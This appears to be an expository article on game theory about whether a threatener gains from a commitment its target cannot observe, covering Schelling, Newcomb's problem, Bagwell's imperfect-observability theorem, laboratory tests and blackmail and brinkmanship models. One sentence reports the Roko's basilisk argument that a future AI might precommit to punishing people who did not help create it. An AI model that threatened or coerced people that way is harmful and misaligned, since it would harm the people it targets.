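# When a Threatener Gains from a Commitment Its Target Cannot Observe

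## The argument and the probabilities it compares

In game theory and decision theory, an agent makes a precommitment, or commitment, when it binds itself to take a later action even if by then it would rather not. A threatener, for example, may commit to punishing another party, the target, for refusing to do what the threatener wants. One argument holds that such a commitment benefits the threatener only if the target is more likely to comply given the commitment than without it. If that is right, a commitment that the target cannot detect can only harm the threatener.

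Suppose a union threatens to strike for a month unless the employer adds a few cents to the hourly wage. The members would lose far more pay in the strike than they would gain from the raise. If the employer refuses and nothing will reopen the question this year, striking would cost the members a month's pay and bring no raise, so they will go to work if they consider only future consequences. An employer who foresees this has no reason to give in.

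In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) used the examples of a costly strike and a driver who threatens to bump any car that does not yield. Neither threatener has an incentive to carry out the threat, before the event or after it. Each may still have an incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end", and a threat that works does not have to be carried out. Schelling interpreted the habits of union officials in the same way. They stir up the membership before wage talks until the negotiators could not settle for less without losing their posts, and management can see that the negotiators no longer control whether the union strikes.

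Schelling also saw that a commitment can hurt the person who makes it if the other side does not know about it. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000 for the house, or forfeit 5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept 16,000 or keep the house. If the seller does not know about the bet, he holds out for 19,000, as he would have done anyway, and the buyer has to turn down a house he would otherwise have gladly bought at that price. Schelling called the device "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the buyer can make it fully evident to the seller.

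### When a commitment pays

Let B be the threatener's benefit from compliance and k its loss from carrying out the punishment. Let p be the probability that the target complies if the threatener has committed to punish, and q the probability that it complies if the threatener has not.

A committed threatener gets B with probability p. With probability 1 − p the target refuses, and the threatener has to pay k. An uncommitted threatener gets B with probability q and otherwise nothing, since after a refusal it has no reason to punish. The expected payoffs are

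committed: pB − (1 − p)k

uncommitted: qB

and committing is the better choice only if

(p − q)B > (1 − p)k.

The left side is the extra compliance that comes with the commitment, multiplied by what compliance is worth. The right side is the expected loss from punishing targets who refuse anyway. If p = q, the left side is zero and the threatener is worse off by (1 − p)k, except in the trivial cases where the target was certain to comply or the threatener would lose nothing by punishing.

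It is not enough for p to be a little larger than q. Solving for the gap gives

p − q > (1 − q)k / (B + k).

Suppose the threatener gains B = 100 from compliance and loses k = 10 by punishing, and one target in five would comply without any commitment. The commitment then has to raise compliance by about 7 percentage points to break even. If k is also 100, it has to raise compliance by 40 points.

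Schelling worked out a close relative of this inequality in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960. In the game that Schelling (1980) analyses there, the target is sure to refuse if nobody threatens it, so q is zero. Compliance is worth 1 to the threatener and punishing costs Y. The threat fails with probability P, and the threatener may bind itself to punish with some probability π short of certainty. The threat is worth making only if

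1 − P − PπY > 0,

which is the inequality above with B = 1, k = Y, q = 0 and, for a threat of certain punishment, π = 1.

π can be set below 1 because a threat, unlike a promise, hurts the one who makes it when it fails. A threatener who fears failure should choose the smallest π that still frightens the target. Schelling lists several ways a threat can fail, including when the threatener has misjudged what the target wants, when the target has already committed itself, and when the threatener commits himself but does not convey it convincingly. In the last case, if the target is sure to ignore a threat it has not taken in, P is 1 and the threat is worth −πY. The threatener then does best to set π to zero, which means making no commitment.

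A threatener can also commit not to punish, as a union does when it signs a no-strike pledge. The pledge changes nothing if the uncommitted union would never strike after a refusal and the employer knows this. Otherwise it can matter a good deal. Suppose that, without a pledge, members would walk out in anger with probability s after a refusal. Staying uncommitted then yields qB − (1 − q)sk. A pledge would remove the second term, but the union would lose any compliance that came from fear of a walkout. If instead the members would never strike but the employer is unsure of this, the union wins some concessions by staying uncommitted that it would lose by signing.

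So q has to describe a threatener that has left open whether it will carry out its threat. Anyone who estimates q from unions under a no-strike pledge may get too low a figure, and would then attribute to the commitment to strike concessions that uncertainty alone would have brought. The possibility of an unplanned walkout also reduces the loss from an undetected commitment, but does not remove it. With p = q the loss is (1 − p)(1 − s)k, because the union might have struck and borne the cost even without the commitment.

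### Where a gap between p and q can come from

A target cannot respond to a commitment as such. It responds to whatever evidence reaches it before it acts, be that a letter, a troop movement or a rumour. Call this evidence the signal, and suppose for simplicity that it has two readings, "committed" and "not committed". Let r be the chance that it reads "committed" when there is a commitment, and f the chance that it reads "committed" when there is none. Let a be the chance that the target complies after a reading of "committed", and b the chance that it complies after the other reading. If the target acts on the signal and on nothing else connected with the commitment, then

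p = ra + (1 − r)b

q = fa + (1 − f)b

and subtracting one from the other gives

p − q = (r − f)(a − b).

The factor r − f measures how informative the signal is, and a − b measures how responsive the target is. Because the two are multiplied, there is no gap if either is zero. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because people who mean such threats generally look different from people who do not, so r is greater than f. Schelling also points out that a threat of mutual harm is useless against someone too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to make his own side give way. For such a target a equals b, so there is no gap however informative the signal is.

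Some numbers show how much the signal has to carry. Let B = 100, k = 10, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2.

| r | f | p | q | Payoff if committed | Payoff if uncommitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 41.7 | 23 | +18.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 31.8 | 32 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 28.5 | 35 | −6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 41.7 | 47 | −5.3 |

The threatener gains 18.7 by committing when the signal is right nine times in ten. If the signal is right only half the time, the threatener loses 6.5, which is the (1 − p)k in the inequality. A signal that is right six times in ten raises compliance by 6 points, but the threatener still loses slightly by committing.

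In the last row, the target nearly always thinks it faces a commitment, and it complies exactly as often as the committed threatener's target does in the first row. The threatener would still do better without a commitment, because the target would believe in one anyway, and a bluffer gets the same compliance without ever bearing the harm of carrying out a punishment. This row is the most likely to mislead, because a threatener might see the compliance and conclude that commitment works.

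These figures hold a and b fixed, but a shrewd target would vary them. It would ignore a signal it knew to be noise. If it was sure that no threatener would ever commit, it might attribute a reading of "committed" to error even when the signal was fairly accurate. The economist Kyle Bagwell based a theorem about first movers on this possibility.

### What the target may be unable to see

"Unobserved commitment" can mean three things. The target may not know that the threatener has made a commitment. It may know this but be unable to tell whether the commitment binds. Or it may be unable to find out whether the threatener carries out the punishment.

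Schelling imagined a society in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound, and in which buyer and seller bargain by post. An oath takes effect when its author signs the letter, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If that party signs an incompatible oath in the meantime, there is no sale. In this case neither side knows whether the other has made a commitment. Now suppose only the members of one sect take the oath seriously. A seller who hears a buyer swear to pay no more than 16,000 knows that the buyer has sworn, but cannot tell whether the oath is binding without knowing whether the buyer belongs to the sect.

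Even a written contract may bind less than it seems to. In the bet on the house, the seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like the commitment undone, since the punishment no longer serves any purpose, so a target who can see a loophole has good reason to expect the threatener to use it.

Schelling illustrated hidden execution with a case from the American aid programme in Europe. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which managed Marshall Plan money, announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had set no base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's policies had reduced its allotment, and the plan struck people as implausible.

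The threatener carries out the punishment only after the target has chosen. In a single encounter, therefore, seeing the punishment cannot influence the target's choice, and only evidence that a commitment exists and binds can make the target comply. The Marshall Plan case is probably not a counterexample. The governments knew before they chose their policies that nobody would be able to check, which gave them a reason to doubt that the agency was bound at all. The same holds for any threatener who stakes a reputation on punishing, because a reputation binds only if somebody will notice a failure to punish. If the target can foresee that the execution will be hidden, it has weaker evidence that the commitment binds.

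A target can also benefit from its own ignorance. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and that a kidnapper who cannot reach the family cannot demand a ransom. If the threatener knows that no message will get through, he knows that p will equal q and has no reason to bind himself. But a target who leaves town after the threatener has bound himself gains nothing, and both of them bear the punishment.

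### An action already taken

The probability that the target complies is p given a commitment and q given none, but people mean different things by "given". Suppose the target chose in private yesterday, and the threatener is deciding today whether to commit. Could committing still raise the probability that the target complied?

Philosophers have argued about questions like this since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent stands before a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the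 agent would take both.

Someone who evaluates the choice causally considers what it will bring about. Her choice cannot change whether the opaque box is full or empty, and in either case taking both boxes gets her a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque one, so she takes both.

An evidential reasoner treats the choice as evidence about whether the million is there. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Taking both is strong evidence that it is not, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars, and the evidential reasoner therefore takes one box.

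Policy evaluation means asking how well the general rule behind the choice does. The predictor decided whether to fill the box by working out what that rule would lead the agent to do, so agents whose rule is to take one box mostly find a million in it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory of this kind. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. It makes no sense to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same.

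The threatener's position can have the same structure. Yesterday the target predicted, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the threatener would commit today, and complied only if it expected a commitment. B is 100 and k is 10, as before. For the evidential reasoner p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so committing is worth 89 and not committing is worth 10. The policy reasoner uses the same probabilities, but takes them to be the chances of compliance under two rules for threateners. The causal reasoner holds that committing today cannot change the probability that the target complied yesterday, so it sets p and q both equal to that probability and finds that committing can only lose (1 − p)k.

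If the causal reasoner could have bound himself before the target made its prediction, he would have agreed with the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a reconciliation along these lines, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. Schelling's threatener similarly has good reason to bind himself beforehand but, if he remained free, would have no good reason to punish afterwards.

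The comparison changes again once the threatener knows that the target has refused. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see that the second box is full. The evidential reasoner now takes both boxes, as the causal reasoner does, because her choice is no longer evidence of anything she does not already know. Only the policy reasoner still leaves the thousand behind. By the same logic, neither a causal nor an evidential reasoner would carry out a threat after a known refusal unless something bound them to it or they gained something else from punishing. A policy reasoner might, but only if the target's choice depended on a forecast of what the threatener would do under its rule.

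Evidential and policy reasoners disagree when a correlation does not arise from anyone's forecast. Suppose a boom fills unions' strike funds, which leads them to commit to striking, and also fills employers' order books, which leads them to concede. Across the economy, committed unions win more often, even when their employers never heard of the commitment. An evidential reasoner who does not know whether there is a boom may count that as a gap between p and q. But the commitments did not cause the concessions, and a union that secretly committed itself because of those figures would pay for strikes without getting any extra raises.

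Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two situations by asking whether a causal reasoner would make a binding commitment in each. They compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The reasoner would gladly commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, because that raises her chance of getting a million. She would decline to commit to giving up smoking, even before the cancer spreads, because that doesn't change her chance of survival.

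Defenders of evidential reasoning answer cases like the lesion by arguing that an agent who knows her own inclinations already has the evidence that her choice would provide, so the correlation disappears. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, constructed a blackmail case to get around that answer. An automated stock trader stands to lose 150 million dollars if a certain scandal breaks, and puts the chance of that at 0.4 per cent. An honest researcher who can predict the trader perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks the trader for 100 million in just two circumstances: there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and the trader will refuse. His message explains all this. The evidential reasoner pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal and 100 million is less than 150 million, even though paying has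 no effect on whether there is a scandal. A trader disposed to pay loses about 100.2 million on average, compared with 0.6 million for one disposed to refuse.

None of this settles who is right about Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists reply that the predictor pays people for reasoning badly, which is no argument against reasoning well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays agents for what they will do, however they arrive at it. The dispute matters to a threatener only if the target had some basis for predicting what the threatener would do. If the target knew nothing about the commitment or how the threatener decides, the causal and the policy reasoner both set p equal to q and decline to commit. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* recounts that in 2010 a user of the forum named Roko argued that a future AI might have precommitted to punish people who had not helped to create it.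 How much a target would have to know was one of the points disputed on the forum afterward.

### Other benefits and costs

The inequality assumes that the threatener gains from committing only by influencing the target's choice, which is often false. A union may value a strike because other employers will learn from it, or because the same employer will before next year's talks. A vengeful threatener may want the punishment for its own sake, and for him k is small or even negative. In Schelling's account of continuing negotiations, the threatening party cites "the long-run value of a fulfilled threat" and doesn't claim to gain from punishing in the case at hand.

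The argument also leaves out the expense of equipping oneself to make a threat and the risk of carrying it out by accident on someone who was going to comply, as when a guard dog bites a visitor who is not trespassing. Schelling mentions both, and they apply as fully to an undetected commitment as to a public one.

If V stands for everything the commitment brings the threatener apart from its influence on this target's choice, less the cost of making it, the condition becomes

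(p − q)B + V > (1 − p)k.

A commitment that the target cannot detect can then benefit the threatener, provided V exceeds (1 − p)k. In the example with the coin-toss signal, where p and q are both 0.35 and the threatener loses 10 by punishing, V would have to exceed 6.5.

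## A first mover whose commitment is seen with error

A classic economic model of commitment concerns output rather than punishment. Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their combined output rises. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm profits from fixing a large output before its rival chooses, because the rival's best reply is then to produce less. Economists call the firm that moves first the leader and the other the follower. If the firms choose at the same time, which is called Cournot competition, neither can gain in this way.

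The leader in this model moves first, and the follower sees exactly what it did. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) separates these two assumptions by giving the follower a small chance of seeing the wrong move. In its example, which *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016) reproduces, each firm chooses between the Cournot output, C, and the Stackelberg output, S. S is large for the leader and small for the follower, so a follower that plays S is yielding to the leader. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

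| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader plays C, which earns it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also plays C, so the leader earns 4. If the follower sees the move perfectly, it answers S with S, which earns it 2 instead of 1, and C with C, which earns it 4 instead of 3. The leader then plays S because it earns 5 from S and only 4 from C.

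Playing S always lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and the follower's giving way always raises it by 2. Let p be the probability that the follower gives way after the leader plays S, and q the probability that it does so after the leader plays C. Playing S is better for the leader only if 2(p − q) > 1, which means p must exceed q by more than one half.

### Why a small error removes the advantage

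Suppose the follower receives a highly informative signal, which reads "S" or "C" and is wrong only one time in a hundred.

Now suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. In an equilibrium each player has correct expectations about the other's strategy, so the follower is sure of S before any signal arrives. If the signal reads "C", either the leader played C or the signal is wrong. The follower gave the first possibility a probability of zero beforehand, and Bayes' rule leaves it there:

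(0 × 0.99) / (0 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.

So the follower concludes that the signal is wrong and plays S, as it would have after the other reading. Its responsiveness is zero, and p and q are both 1. The leader could therefore earn 6 by switching to C, because the follower would dismiss the accurate signal as a mistake. Since the leader would switch, the follower was wrong to be sure that the leader had played S, and the supposed equilibrium does not exist.

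In one equilibrium, the leader is certain to play C and the follower answers C to every signal. If the leader switched to S, its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where players choose without randomizing, and it gives the leader the same payoff as if the follower could not observe its move at all.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the error. An error rate of one in a million would have the same effect, because a follower that is certain of the leader's move can still attribute a contradictory signal to error. A signal of "C" proves that the leader played C only if there is no error.

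Bagwell's theorem extends this to other games. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) gives the theorem's conditions for a duopoly, which are that there are finitely many outputs and signals and that the leader's choice does not affect which signals are possible. The second condition can matter more than the error rate. Suppose the follower relies on an informant who always reports "S" when the leader plays S, but who notices only half the time when the leader plays C and otherwise reports "S". By the measure r − f, the informant is much less informative than the first signal, at 0.5 compared with 0.98. Yet the leader can now play S in equilibrium, because a report of "C" cannot be a mistake and the follower will act on it. A leader that switched to C would earn 6 if the informant missed it and 4 if he noticed, for an average of 5, which is no better than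 playing S.

A lost message is less harmful than a false one for the same reason. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) studies a follower that sees the leader's move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. In its version of the duopoly, once that probability exceeds three quarters, the leader chooses the large output in the only equilibrium. A follower that has seen nothing also gives way, because it expects the large output and knows it would probably have seen any other choice.

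### A leader that sometimes plays C

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. If players may randomize, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium that gives the leader nearly the full advantage of moving first when the error is small.

With an error of 1 per cent, the leader in this equilibrium plays S with probability 0.99. The follower reads "C" either because the leader played S and the signal is wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or because the leader played C and the signal is right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99. These are equal, so after reading "C" the follower thinks S and C equally likely. Playing S would earn it 2 if the leader played S and 3 if the leader played C, while playing C would earn it 1 or 4. Both average 2.5, so the follower is indifferent.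 After reading "S", the follower is almost certain that the leader played S, so it plays S too.

The leader will randomize only if S and C pay it equally, which requires a gap of exactly one half between p and q. Let y be the probability that the follower gives way after a reading of "C". Then

p = 0.99 + 0.01y

q = 0.01 + 0.99y

p − q = 0.98(1 − y) = 0.5

and y is about 0.49. The leader earns 3 + 2p, or about 4.99.

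For an error rate ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, and y is (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

| Error | Leader plays S | Follower gives way after "C" | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 4.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 4.88 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 4.50 |

At an error of 25 per cent, the follower has to believe every signal to produce a gap of one half. If the error is any larger, nothing the follower does can make S worth playing, and the equilibrium disappears. Turocy found the same limit numerically. He also found a third equilibrium at an error of 1 per cent, in which the leader seldom plays S and gets a payoff of about 4.01.

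So the same game has equilibria worth 4, 4.01 and 4.99 to the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that nobody has justified leaving out the mixed equilibria, and they propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one worth 4.99. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that the existence of an equilibrium like this doesn't depend on Bagwell's particular numbers. Unless some payoffs happen to tie, every such game without noise has at least one subgame perfect outcome that equilibria with a little noise come close to. Subgame perfect means that players would also respond sensibly to moves nobody expected. Bagwell's game without noise has only one subgame perfect outcome, which is worth 5 to the leader.

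It is harder to explain why real players would play this way. The follower has to give way after "C" about 49 per cent of the time, although it has no reason of its own to prefer that rate to 20 or 80 per cent. If it gave way more often, the leader would switch to always playing C. The follower also gains nothing from reading the signal, since it earns 2.01 on average, exactly what it would earn by ignoring the signal and always playing S.

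Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to an earlier step in Bagwell's argument, in which the follower is as confident in its expectation of the leader's move as in an observed fact. They think real followers have at least a little doubt about whether the leader is rational, or about what it wants and believes. Such a follower can learn from the signal even if the leader never randomizes.

### Leaders of different kinds

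Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, adds this kind of doubt to the model. The leader knows something about itself that the follower does not, such as a firm's own production costs. Maggi asks how this uncertainty and the error in the signal together affect the value of commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer show that the follower learns nothing useful from the signal if every kind of leader makes the same move, but that the signal can change the follower's best reply if different kinds make different moves, even when nobody randomizes.

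In Bagwell's game, a few unusual leaders are enough. Suppose 5 per cent of leaders have costs so high that they always play C, 5 per cent have costs so low that they always play S, and the rest have the payoffs in the table. The signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

If the ordinary leaders play S, then 95 per cent of all leaders do. The follower sees "C" correctly with probability 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 and by mistake with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. A reading of "C" is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time, and the follower should believe it. If the ordinary leaders play C instead, the same arithmetic applies to a reading of "S", and the follower should believe that.

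So the follower does best to act on the signal whatever the ordinary leaders do, even if they randomize. The gap between p and q is 0.98, so an ordinary leader plays S and earns 4.98. This is now the only equilibrium, and Bagwell's no longer exists.

The result holds only if each unusual group's share of leaders is larger than the error rate. If only one leader in 200 always played C and the ordinary leaders played S, a reading of "C" would be wrong two times in three. The follower would ignore the reading again, and the ordinary leaders could no longer play S with certainty.

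### Followers that have to pay to look

A follower may be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only at a cost. In 2004 Felix Várdy showed that even a tiny cost eliminates the leader's advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium. In such an equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it has no reason to incur the cost of looking, and if it never looks, the leader has no reason to play S.

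Randomizing can again preserve the leader's advantage in Bagwell's game. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. The leader plays S 99 per cent of the time, and the follower looks half the time and gives way whenever it has not looked. Looking helps the follower only the 1 per cent of the time that the leader has played C, when it raises the follower's payoff by 1. The expected gain is therefore 0.01, which exactly offsets the loss from looking. The leader earns 5 from S. From C it earns 6 if the follower does not look and 4 if it does, which also averages 5, so the leader keeps its whole advantage.

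John Morgan and Várdy studied followers of this kind in the laboratory in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004). They extended the theory in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), which shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action leaves equilibrium payoffs exactly what they would be if the action were unobservable. These games include the usual duopoly in which firms can choose any output.

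Bagwell's leader can randomize because it has only two outputs and can be indifferent between them. A leader with a continuous range of outputs may have no two equally good ones. Suppose its profit is a strictly concave function of its output (a curve that bends downward throughout), both when the follower looks and when it does not. The leader's expected profit is a weighted average of these two curves, so it has a single highest point. The follower can therefore predict the leader's output and does not pay to look.

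Morgan and Várdy also find that the value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational. They use a quantal response model, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. Because the leader sometimes makes mistakes, the follower has a reason to look at what it did. If Bagwell's leader means to play S but plays C by mistake one time in twenty, looking is worth 0.05 to the follower, so the follower will look if doing so costs less than that.

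The advantage of moving first also depends on what the follower can observe. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005), Morgan and Várdy compare two kinds of competition for a prize. In one, the follower can observe the leader's effort at a cost, and the advantage vanishes because the follower can work out the leader's best effort without looking. In the other, the follower can observe, at a cost, how effective the effort turned out to be. The advantage can then survive because effectiveness depends partly on luck, which the follower cannot work out without looking.

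Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, argues that commitment loses its value in such contests because the follower must buy either perfect information or none. If the follower can instead choose how precise a signal to buy, and the leader is the favourite to win, there is an equilibrium in which the leader earns more than it would under free and perfect observation. However, the leader in this model hands its choice to a randomizing device, and the model makes the strong assumption that false signals follow the same odds as the device's choices.

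### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin. They rescaled his payoffs into German marks without changing the equilibria. If the leader played S and the follower gave way, for example, the leader received 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. Forty students played with a perfect signal, forty with one that was wrong 1 per cent of the time, and forty with one that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

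In the two versions with errors, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of a hundred numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower wrote a reply on the sealed envelope and only then opened it. Out of 20 leaders in each version, these numbers played S:

| Round | No error | 1% error | 10% error |
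|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, every leader in the last two columns would play C. By the fifth round, 19 of 20 were playing S with the 1 per cent error, more than with no error. Huck and Müller attribute the decline in the first column largely to boredom, since the students had understood that version by the second round and some seemed to vary their play for a change. With the 10 per cent error, play was still moving towards S when the session ended, so Huck and Müller ran ten more rounds with 22 new students. In the first round, 3 of 11 leaders played S, but 9 of 11 did in each of the last three.

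The leaders had good reason to play S, because the followers believed the signals. When the signal read "S", followers refused to give way in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 per cent), compared with 10.4 per cent among followers who had seen the leader play S with no chance of error.

Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have settled on the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. The leaders' choices in the final rounds are consistent with it. The evidence from followers is weaker, because few of them received a reading of "C" in those rounds. Across all rounds with errors, followers gave way after "C" in 14 of about 100 cases. In the mixed equilibrium, they would do so 49 per cent of the time when the error is 1 per cent, and 38 per cent of the time when it is 10 per cent.

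The results look more like the game with different kinds of leader. In the last round with a 1 per cent error, one leader in 20 played C, so leaders playing C were more common than false signals. In the last three rounds of the long session, 2 of 11 leaders played C and the error was 10 per cent, so there too a "C" signal was more likely to be true than false, and the followers were right to believe it. The two leaders were the same people each time, and they told the experimenters that they found C less risky. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a group of ordinary people includes enough unusual players to make an imperfect signal worth heeding.

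The first round may be the better guide for a threatener who will meet a target only once, because the leaders learned to trust the followers' reactions over several rounds, with full feedback after each, and such a threatener gets no practice with the target. With a 10 per cent error, 7 of 20 leaders played S in the first round, compared with 15 of 20 when the follower could see perfectly. The long session began in much the same way.

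### From an opening move to a threat

A firm that floods the market and a union that binds itself to strike both give up an option in order to change what someone else does. Bagwell's reasoning applies to the union as well. An imperfect signal will not sway an employer who is already certain whether the union has bound itself.

The follower responds to goods that are already on the market, which the leader cannot take back. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) says that a model of this kind requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees what the leader has committed to. An opening move meets the first requirement because it is already complete. A threat, by contrast, concerns a future act, so the target may doubt that the commitment will hold.

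A leader can also commit to playing each action with a set probability. If Bagwell's leader could visibly bind itself to play S with a probability just over one half, the follower would give way, and the leader would earn nearly 5.5, because it would play the more profitable C almost half the time. Schelling's threatener uses the same device when he binds himself to punish with a probability short of certainty. The device works only if the other side can see the probabilities. A follower that sees one large output cannot tell whether the leader was bound to produce it or had tossed a coin. A target who must answer a threat before any punishment occurs sees even less.

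The commitments also differ in when they hurt the player who makes them. Bagwell's leader loses 1 by playing S even when the follower gives way, whereas a threatener bears the loss from punishing only when the target refuses. Suppose every target expects a commitment and complies whatever signal it sees. The threatener gets B with or without the commitment, so he gains nothing by dropping it, and these strategies form an equilibrium despite the imperfect signal. That does not contradict Bagwell's theorem, because the same strategies form an equilibrium when the target sees nothing.

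That equilibrium breaks down if the threatener loses anything by making the commitment, or if a few targets are certain to refuse. Let B be 100 and k be 10, as in the earlier examples, and suppose one target in ten cannot comply. The other nine would lose twice as much from the punishment as from complying, and the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If those nine all complied regardless of the signal, the threatener would gain an expected 1 by not committing, so he would stop committing. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, he never commits, nobody complies and he earns nothing.

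There is again a mixed equilibrium, worth about 89 to the threatener. He commits 99 per cent of the time, and targets who can comply do so about 99 per cent of the time even when the signal says he has not committed. Because the threat seldom fails, punishing lowers his payoff by only about 1 on average, so the target needs to respond only slightly to the signal. A gap of 1 percentage point between p and q is enough to offset the loss, whereas Bagwell's leader needed a gap of 50 points.

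Which equilibrium the players reach therefore matters far more to the threatener than to Bagwell's leader, since the threatener gets nothing in one and 89 in another. As with the firms, a few unusual threateners could eliminate the equilibrium without commitments. If 5 per cent always bound themselves and 5 per cent never did, targets who could comply would do best to believe the signal, and an ordinary threatener would do best to commit.

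## Threats to one victim and to a series of market entrants

The threateners considered so far could all bind themselves, whether or not their targets could tell. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, consider a threatener who cannot. He demands money, and after the target pays or refuses, he decides whether to carry out the threat, which he can do only once.

Suppose a blackmailer could ruin a politician by publishing a letter, but would be arrested for doing so. Like the union that has not bound itself to strike, he would not carry out his threat if the politician refused to pay, so the politician pays nothing. More time to bargain would not help him, because he would face the same choice after every refusal.

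The blackmailer has a different problem if he would profit from carrying out the threat. Suppose a newspaper would pay him 10 for the letter. The politician now believes the threat, but she has no reason to think paying will stop him. If there is a last date on which he can sell, he will sell on that date whatever she has paid, so she won't pay then. On the date before, he expects no further payments, so he sells then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so he sells at once and she pays nothing. He needs a way to commit himself not to punish her.

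If there is no last date, Shavell and Spier find an equilibrium in which the target pays a little at a time. Suppose the blackmailer values a payment next month at nine tenths of the same payment today. Just after he receives one payment, all the later ones together are worth nine times that amount to him. He will keep the letter to himself if the politician pays at least 1.11 a month and he expects her to continue.

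### Threats that only risk disaster

A threatener who would lose by carrying out the threat can still extract money if he can take a smaller step that might lead to disaster. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) analyse such steps in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* and compare them to shooting over someone's head.

Suppose a war would cost an aggressor 10 a year for ever and its neighbour 100 a year. The aggressor demands tribute of 20 a year. It can also stage a border incident, which starts a war one time in twenty. If the neighbour stops paying and the aggressor does nothing, the neighbour concludes that the threat is empty and never pays again. If the aggressor stages an incident, there is a 95 per cent chance that the tribute resumes and a 5 per cent chance of war, which is worth an average of

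0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5

a year. That is better than nothing, so the aggressor will stage incidents for as long as the neighbour withholds the tribute, and the neighbour does better to keep paying. An aggressor that could choose only between peace and all-out war would extract nothing.

The aggressor in this equilibrium never has to bind itself. It has a reason to punish each time because it would otherwise lose the tribute. That reason depends on the neighbour seeing what the aggressor does, since an incident it never noticed could not persuade it to resume payment. Schwarz and Sonin assume that both sides see everything. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the neighbour never pays, so brinkmanship makes extortion possible but does not guarantee it.

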